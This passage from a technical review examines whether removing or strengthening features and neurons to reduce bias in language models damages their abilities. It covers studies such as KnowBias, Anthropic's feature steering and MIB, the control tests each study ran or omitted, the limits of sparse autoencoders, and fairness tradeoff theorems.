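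The method may also exaggerate the damage. The intervention needs a second version of each input to supply the replacement signals. For the control tests, Chandna and colleagues made these versions by replacing every noun with "XYZ" or by swapping two random words. Signals from these sentences could give the model wrong information about the names or grammar being tested, which is the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. Replacing the signals on an equal number of random edges would show how much this adds to the losses, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. It also reports only percentage changes, so readers cannot check how far above chance the models scored before the intervention.

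The bias measure also has a problem, because a model that praised every nationality equally would score as strongly biased. In Llama-2, 216 of the 224 nationalities led to mostly positive words.

### Why the two studies may differ

Martra and colleagues tested abilities after removing at most 20 neurons, a much smaller cut than Chandna and colleagues made by replacing hundreds or thousands of edges at once. A single edge can carry the combined output of thousands of neurons.

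The cuts were also in different places. In all three models Martra and colleagues examined, the average neuron score was highest in the final layer, where little processing remains before the model outputs a word. In GPT-2 Small, the important edges were concentrated in layers 2 to 6, whose output many later layers can use.

The model's size may also matter. GPT-2 Small has 85 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Llama-3.2-1B, and may have less spare capacity to make up for lost edges. But it also lost about ten times as large a share of its edges as GPT-2 Large did, so either difference could explain its greater damage.

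Some control tests are more closely related to the bias than others. CoNLL-2003 includes a category for miscellaneous names, such as nationalities, so it is closely related to the sentences about nationalities used to choose some of the edges. This fits the results for GPT-2 Small, where cutting those edges harmed name recognition far more than cutting the edges for professions. It does not explain why CoLA scores fell just as much, since few judgements about grammar depend on nationality. Running the same control tests on the same model after each kind of cut would help to test this explanation.

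### Strengthening neurons that recognise bias

A model can often recognise a stereotype as biased and still reproduce it. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) used this ability to recognise bias to reduce it, without removing anything from the model. Their method, KnowBias, looks for the neurons that help a model recognise bias and makes them more active.

They asked the models 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, where the expected answer is "no". They used integrated gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution to that answer. They kept the neurons whose contribution was at least 10% of the largest contribution on at least 5% or 10% of the questions, depending on the model. This gave 384 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, 723 in Qwen3-4B and 138 in Llama-3.1-8B, or between 0.03% and 0.21% of each model's neurons. While the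 models ran, they multiplied the activity of these neurons by 2 in the Llama models and by 3.5 in Qwen.

The table below compares KnowBias with other methods, including CRISPR, which removes neurons associated with biased answers. The bias scores come from StereoSet, in which a model chooses between a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant continuation. The best score is 1, which requires a model to be unbiased and to choose sensible continuations. The last column is the average accuracy on four tests of science and everyday reasoning. For CRISPR, this accuracy is also averaged across its gender, race and religion versions.

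| Model | Method | Gender | Race | Religion | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KnowBias | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CRISPR | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | KnowBias | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | CRISPR | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 82.0% |
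| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 66.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KnowBias | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISPR | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 62.2% |

KnowBias improved seven of the nine StereoSet scores and, on average, damaged reasoning less than CRISPR did. Strengthening the same number of random neurons in Llama-3.2-3B left the gender score at 0.71, so the choice of neurons mattered. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, KnowBias moved that model's race score from −0.043 to −0.026, where zero means no bias.

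KnowBias lowered all eight reasoning scores in the two more capable models, and for each score the 95% confidence intervals before and after do not overlap. Pan and colleagues write that the method largely preserves general abilities, but they flag a loss only when it reaches 5% of the original score. Four of the losses under KnowBias are between 4.8% and 5%, so they are not flagged.

The evidence on near abilities is more encouraging. On one of the eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues built for difference awareness, KnowBias raised Llama-3.2-3B's DiffAware score from 0.24 to 0.33 and its CtxtAware score from 0.23 to 0.47. The model became better at distinguishing between groups where it should and at treating them alike elsewhere. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that making a model more aware of race can reduce its bias. But Pan and colleagues tested only one model, and even with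 KnowBias, that model correctly answered only a third of the questions that called for a distinction.

### Anthropic's earlier steering study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tried strengthening features to reduce bias. It tested 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, by adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations, with a steering factor between −20 and 20. MMLU accuracy changed little for any of the features between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

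*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) reports a similar range for PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, and gives an example from beyond that range. With a feature for awareness of gender bias at a factor of 12, the model was asked to complete a sentence about a nurse but wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

Even within the safe range, features affected other kinds of bias. Raising the factor for gender-bias awareness from −5 to 5 increased gender bias on BBQ by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the feature had no apparent link to age. A feature for multiple perspectives worked better, reducing age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% at a factor of 5. A feature for neutrality also reduced bias in all nine BBQ categories, but according to Durmus it lowered the model's accuracy on BBQ as well, a drop that MMLU alone would not have revealed.

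Anthropic estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question. This made the results noisy, so small losses within the safe range could have gone unnoticed.

### What an average over 57 subjects can hide

MMLU has 57 subjects, and most studies report a single score for all of them. If an ablation lowers that score by half a point, the loss could be spread evenly across subjects or come almost entirely from one. The table assumes that every subject has the same weight.

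| Change in the subjects | Worst subject | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All 57 lose 0.5 points | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| One loses 28 points, and 56 stay the same | −28 | −0.49 |
| One loses 28 points, and 56 gain 0.5 | −28 | 0 |

A loss of 28 points would take a subject from 53% to 25%, the level of guessing. If that subject were professional medicine, the model could no longer answer medical questions, but its overall score would barely change. A drop in a small subject is even easier to miss when every question counts equally. The test has 14,042 questions, so 28 more wrong answers in a subject with 100 questions would lower the overall score by only 0.2 points.

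None of these studies reports its ability tests in enough detail to rule out such a loss. Li and colleagues give one MMLU score per model, and their largest drop, 0.40 points, could come from a 23-point drop in a single subject. Martra and colleagues also give only overall scores, as do Karvonen and Marks for the MMLU losses under affine editing. Anthropic shows MMLU accuracy for each feature but not for each subject. Pan and colleagues and Chandna and colleagues used other tests instead of MMLU and report only overall results for them. Shan and Mueller come closest, because they print the model's answers for a few individual professions, but they did not test general knowledge.

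Publishing all 57 scores before and after the intervention would solve most of the problem. The largest drop would still need to be compared with what chance would produce, because the largest of 57 changes can be big by chance alone.

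## Telling entanglement apart from a blunt intervention

Ability tests can show that an ablation damaged a model, but not why. The model may use the same features for bias and ability, which is entanglement. The loss can also come from the test data, from the SAE, or from the way the researcher edited the activations. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that separates it |
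|---|---|---|
| The model uses the same features for bias and ability | Ability falls with bias at every strength of the edit, whatever the method | Double dissociation, which should fail |
| Group and outcome go together in the world | Ability falls on data with the correlation but not on balanced data | A balanced test set |
| The SAE mixes several concepts in one feature or splits one concept over many | Another SAE, or a method without one, does a different amount of damage | A second feature dictionary |
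| The edit removes too many features | Small edits reduce bias cheaply, and removing equally active random features also does damage | A dose-response curve and random features |
| The edit pushes activations outside their normal range | The loss shrinks when normal values replace the zeros | A second removal method |

Several of these can be true at once, so a researcher should run all the tests instead of stopping at the first positive result.

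### Running the tests

One can begin by removing random features that match the chosen ones in activity, since removing a silent feature does nothing. For each chosen feature, one picks another from the same layer that is active about as often and as strongly at the edited tokens, but is on neither the attribution list nor the correlation list. By chance alone, the chosen set would do more damage than all of 99 such random sets about 1% of the time. With Shan and Mueller's 523 prompts, this test would take about 52,000 runs. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses a random control in the same way, to separate the effect of removing particular parameters from the effect of removing parameters at all.

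Next comes the dose-response curve, which shows how bias and ability change as the edit gets stronger. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) uses

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(w \cdot h)\,w, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the activation $h$ alone and $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely. With SAE features, one multiplies each strength by $1 - \alpha$. Suppose half strength removes 80% of the bias and costs one point of accuracy, while full strength removes the rest and costs ten points. Most of the bias is then cheap to remove, and someone who tested only full strength would miss this. The curve should use the probabilities of the labels, because a model that always picks the most probable label changes its answer only when another label overtakes it.

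A single large edit can also make two different kinds of damage look alike. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes an attempt to imitate two human language disorders, Broca's aphasia (halting speech) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with little meaning). The researchers switched off growing shares of the components in two models and scored the models on a clinical language test. Switching off equally large random sets of components left the scores fairly high, even when the sets were large, so the choice of components mattered. In OLMo, which uses all its parameters on every token, the scores for the two disorders soon fell to similarly low levels. They stayed further apart in OLMoE, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and the gap widened when about 2% of the components were off.

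The researcher then removes the same features by a second method, such as replacing their values with averages, because the method can matter: zeroing broke the Gemma-3 models, while affine editing did not. But replacing one value with another normal value can still produce an abnormal activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. If the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre.

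Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common kinds of intervention, including SAE reconstruction. A shift is harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, but harmful if it triggers a pathway that normal inputs never use. The model may then give a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the removed feature, or give the answer the researcher expected through a process it doesn't normally use.

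*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a good check for this problem, from experiments on how Gemma 3 states its confidence in an answer. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, both within the natural variation between inputs. The researchers also made the same edits one token later. In one experiment, editing at the position of interest restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while editing one token later restored none. The activations had moved by similar amounts at both positions, so the size of the shift alone couldn't explain the effect.

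If the damage persists, the researcher repeats the search with an SAE of a different size or design, and preferably also with a method that doesn't use an SAE.

The hardest test to pass is a double dissociation, in which one edit changes the bias without damaging the ability and another damages the ability without changing the bias. The first result alone would be ambiguous, because the ability might survive almost any edit. The second shows that the ability can be damaged, and that damaging it does not automatically change the bias.

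Both results also have to hold on new prompts. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), another study of artificial aphasia, searched for attention heads whose removal would produce each of two disorders. The two sets of heads had a median overlap of 54% of the smaller set, about three times what would be expected by chance. On new prompts, the damaged models still had trouble with language but showed the intended disorder in only 1 of 184 answers, so the removals had mostly caused general damage rather than two specific deficits.

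### Which tests the Gemma-2 study ran

Shan and Mueller ran none of these tests in full. They always zeroed the top 100 features per layer, reported no random controls, and used only one family of SAEs, Gemma Scope. Their Gemma-2-2B experiment repeated the method on another model, so it did not test a second dictionary on Gemma-2-9B.

The results for race came closest to a double dissociation. Removing the name task's attribution features reduced racial bias and left name recognition largely intact, while removing the job task's correlation features damaged name recognition without reducing the bias. The model therefore can't depend on exactly the same features for racial stereotypes and for recognising race, which counts against the claim that the two are deeply entangled. But the dissociation is imperfect, because the second edit increased the bias rather than leaving it unchanged, and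 the first edit stopped working when the label came first.

This comparison isn't possible for education because it has no separate control task. A dose-response curve and a second removal method would be the most useful additions, because both reuse the features Shan and Mueller already selected.

### When the SAE is at fault

An SAE might fail to separate two concepts that the model keeps apart. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that can detect such failures, because it compares several ways of locating the same concept in a model's activations. Its task closest to debiasing concerns a city's country, continent and language. For example, a researcher takes the features thought to encode a city's country from a text about Tokyo and inserts them into a prompt about Paris. If the features encode only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still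 answer that people there speak French. The answer should change in half of the tests and stay the same in the other half, so inserting the whole activation, which changes all three attributes, scores only about 50%.

SAE features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector in almost every comparison on the benchmark. The researchers selected both with the same learned mask. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. Unlike an SAE, it uses examples of the concept to learn which directions represent it.

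Later results point the same way. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the outcome of an open competition on the benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct results on the city task for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over its layers:

| What the researcher replaces | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 |
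| SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Ordinary dimensions | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Directions found by DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Features from DAS with a nonlinear step | 84 | 70 | 72 |

The best method reached 70% at separating a city's country from its language and continent. The SAE reached only 50% on the same model, which is hardly better than replacing everything, so someone who had tried only the SAE could have concluded that these attributes were too entangled to separate. The degrees and social status of professions might also be easier to separate than the Gemma Scope features suggest.

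A method that learns from examples can, if it is flexible enough, construct a concept that the model does not use, and Arad and colleagues call for more controls to rule this out. The nonlinear method in the table is the simpler of two that one team submitted, and it did about as well as the more flexible one.

SAE features sometimes work better than ordinary units. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues on professors and nurses, removing SAE features separated gender from profession, while removing the same number of neurons did not. Marks and colleagues picked the units with the largest effects, whereas *MIB* uses a mask trained on examples, and that training may help ordinary dimensions more than SAE features.

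In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. The activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, which would normally be considered a reasonable reconstruction. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. They mostly found the features that were active most often. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, one of the three weak designs.

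If real models resemble this artificial case, an SAE could easily miss a rarely used feature, such as one for the training that physicians need. That information would then end up in the reconstruction error or be mixed into other features, and ablating those features could accidentally damage the model's knowledge of physicians. But the artificial features were random directions, and nobody knows how closely a language model's features resemble them.

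Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping part of each SAE fixed at, or close to, its random starting values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. They tested causal editing with the same kind of attribute task as *MIB*. A debiasing study could include a partly random SAE as a control. If removing its features reduced bias just as well, the result would not depend on the features the trained SAE had learned.

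Interpretability is a poor guide for choosing a second dictionary. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models, including Gemma-2-9B, and found a rank correlation of 0.30 between how interpretable an SAE was and how well its features steered the model. At that correlation, the more interpretable of two SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time. When the researchers used only the features that changed the model's predictions most, the correlation fell to about zero. It is therefore better to try several designs and levels of sparsity than to rely on one SAE with readable features.

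### Separate features with shared effects

In their experiment with generated sentences, Mueller and colleagues measured how much steering a feature for one concept disturbs other concepts. They used grammar rules to generate 382,884 training sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The rules let them control how often two properties occurred together, for example by making sentences about science mostly positive. They varied this only in the SAEs' training data and left the language models unchanged.

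For each of the 11 possible values, such as "past" or "science", they found the feature with the strongest influence on it. They set that feature to five times its highest strength in the training data, and used simple classifiers on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every value. Let $\Delta_i \log p(z_j)$ be the change in the log-probability of value $z_j$ after steering the feature for value $z_i$. Steering independence and steering selectivity are then

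$$I_S = \frac{\left|\Delta_i \log p(z_i)\right|}{\sum_{j \neq i} \left|\Delta_j \log p(z_i)\right|}, \qquad S_S = \frac{\left|\Delta_i \log p(z_i)\right|}{\sum_{j \neq i} \left|\Delta_i \log p(z_j)\right|}$$

The sums leave out other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. Independence is high if only one feature affects "positive", and selectivity is high if the feature for "positive" affects little else.

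With a standard ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, selectivity averaged 0.25, and the highest score was 1.16. A score of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That sum covers seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is about half the size of the intended effect. The average score is only about twice the 0.11 to 0.14 that a feature would get if it affected every value equally. Independence was also low, averaging 0.21.

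Neither correlated training data nor a lack of sparsity explains the result. Average selectivity was 0.25 whether the correlation between the two properties was 0.1 or 0.9. The ReLU SAE was not sparse, with about half of its features active at once, but another type of SAE with only 0.6% active also scored 0.25 at the lower correlation.

The side effects were very predictable, however. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features together, the combined effect almost equalled the sum of the separate effects:

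$$\Delta_{ij}(z_i) \approx \Delta_i(z_i) + \Delta_j(z_i)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in log-odds. The sum predicted the real change with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. They call such features disjoint and conclude that each acts on a separate subspace of the activations.

Features can be disjoint without being independent because the later layers can use both of them for both concepts. Suppose two features have directions at right angles and strengths $a$ and $b$, and the later layers compute

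$$\text{sentiment} = 3a + b, \qquad \text{tense} = 0.8a + 2b$$

Raising $a$ by 1 raises sentiment by 3 and tense by 0.8. Raising $b$ by 1 raises sentiment by 1 and tense by 2. Raising both by 1 raises sentiment by 4 and tense by 2.8, the sums of the separate effects. The features don't overlap and their effects add up, but each one also changes the other's concept.

In this example, raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $b$ by 0.4 changes sentiment without changing tense. Sentiment rises by 2.6, and the two effects on tense cancel out. This would be impossible only if both concepts used $a$ and $b$ in the same proportions. Low selectivity for single features therefore does not prove entanglement in the strict sense, because a combination of features may achieve what no single one can. Mueller and colleagues also found that each concept was spread over many features, and that a classifier needed at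 least ten of them before it stopped improving much. Simple classifiers on the whole activation identified each concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the others, so the information was still separable in the models' activations.

The $R^2$ is weaker evidence for separate subspaces than it seems. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, the effects of two directions add up equally well whether or not the directions overlap. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may also push activations outside their normal range, which could explain some of the side effects.

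### A limit that no method can avoid

Some losses would occur even with a perfect dictionary and a perfect edit. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this for predictors that satisfy demographic parity, which means they give positive predictions at the same rate in two groups. If the true rates of the outcome differ between the groups, the predictor's error rates in the two groups must add up to at least that difference.

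Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of the other have a degree, and a predictor says "degree" for a share $q$ of each. Within a group, the error rate is at least the gap between the predicted and true shares, because every missing or surplus "degree" is a mistake. Therefore

$$\text{Err}_1 + \text{Err}_2 \;\ge\; |0.7 - q| + |0.4 - q| \;\ge\; 0.3$$

If $q = 0.5$, the error rates are at least 20% and 10%. Whatever the value of $q$, at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. The overall error rate can be much lower. If the second group is a tenth of the population and has all the errors, the predictor is wrong about 30% of that group but only 3% of people overall. If the requirement is relaxed so that the predicted shares may differ by 0.1, the minimum sum of the two error rates falls to 0.2.

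The minimum depends only on the data, not on how the predictor works, so a loss of this size is no evidence of entanglement inside a model. In the training biographies that Marks and colleagues used, where gender predicted profession perfectly, a predictor with demographic parity would have had error rates adding up to at least 1. In their balanced test set, the minimum was zero.

Choosing a different standard of fairness can also avoid the limit. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups instead of equal predictions. A perfect predictor meets this standard even when the true rates differ between them.

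The limit applies to a program that predicts from people's biographies whether they are teachers. Women in the United States are more likely than men to be teachers, so the program must make mistakes if it has to predict "teacher" equally often for both. The limit also applies when a model predicts the group itself, such as gender. A model that answers "male" and "female" equally often for every job will guess the gender of real workers no better than chance, which is the purpose of removing the stereotype. Applying the same rule to names would destroy the model's ability to recognise gender from them, so parity is the wrong target there.

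For education, the limit applies if a model predicts the degrees of individual people from groups with different graduation rates and must predict each degree equally often in every group. Shan and Mueller's task is different because its questions are about job titles and don't mention anyone's race or gender. Fairness does not require a model to predict doctorates for lawyers and janitors at the same rate. Almost all physicians have a doctoral or professional degree, whatever their race or gender, so the true rates hardly differ between groups and the minimum error is close to zero. Under the theorem, a model can therefore be free of racial and gender bias and still correctly predict which degree a physician needs.
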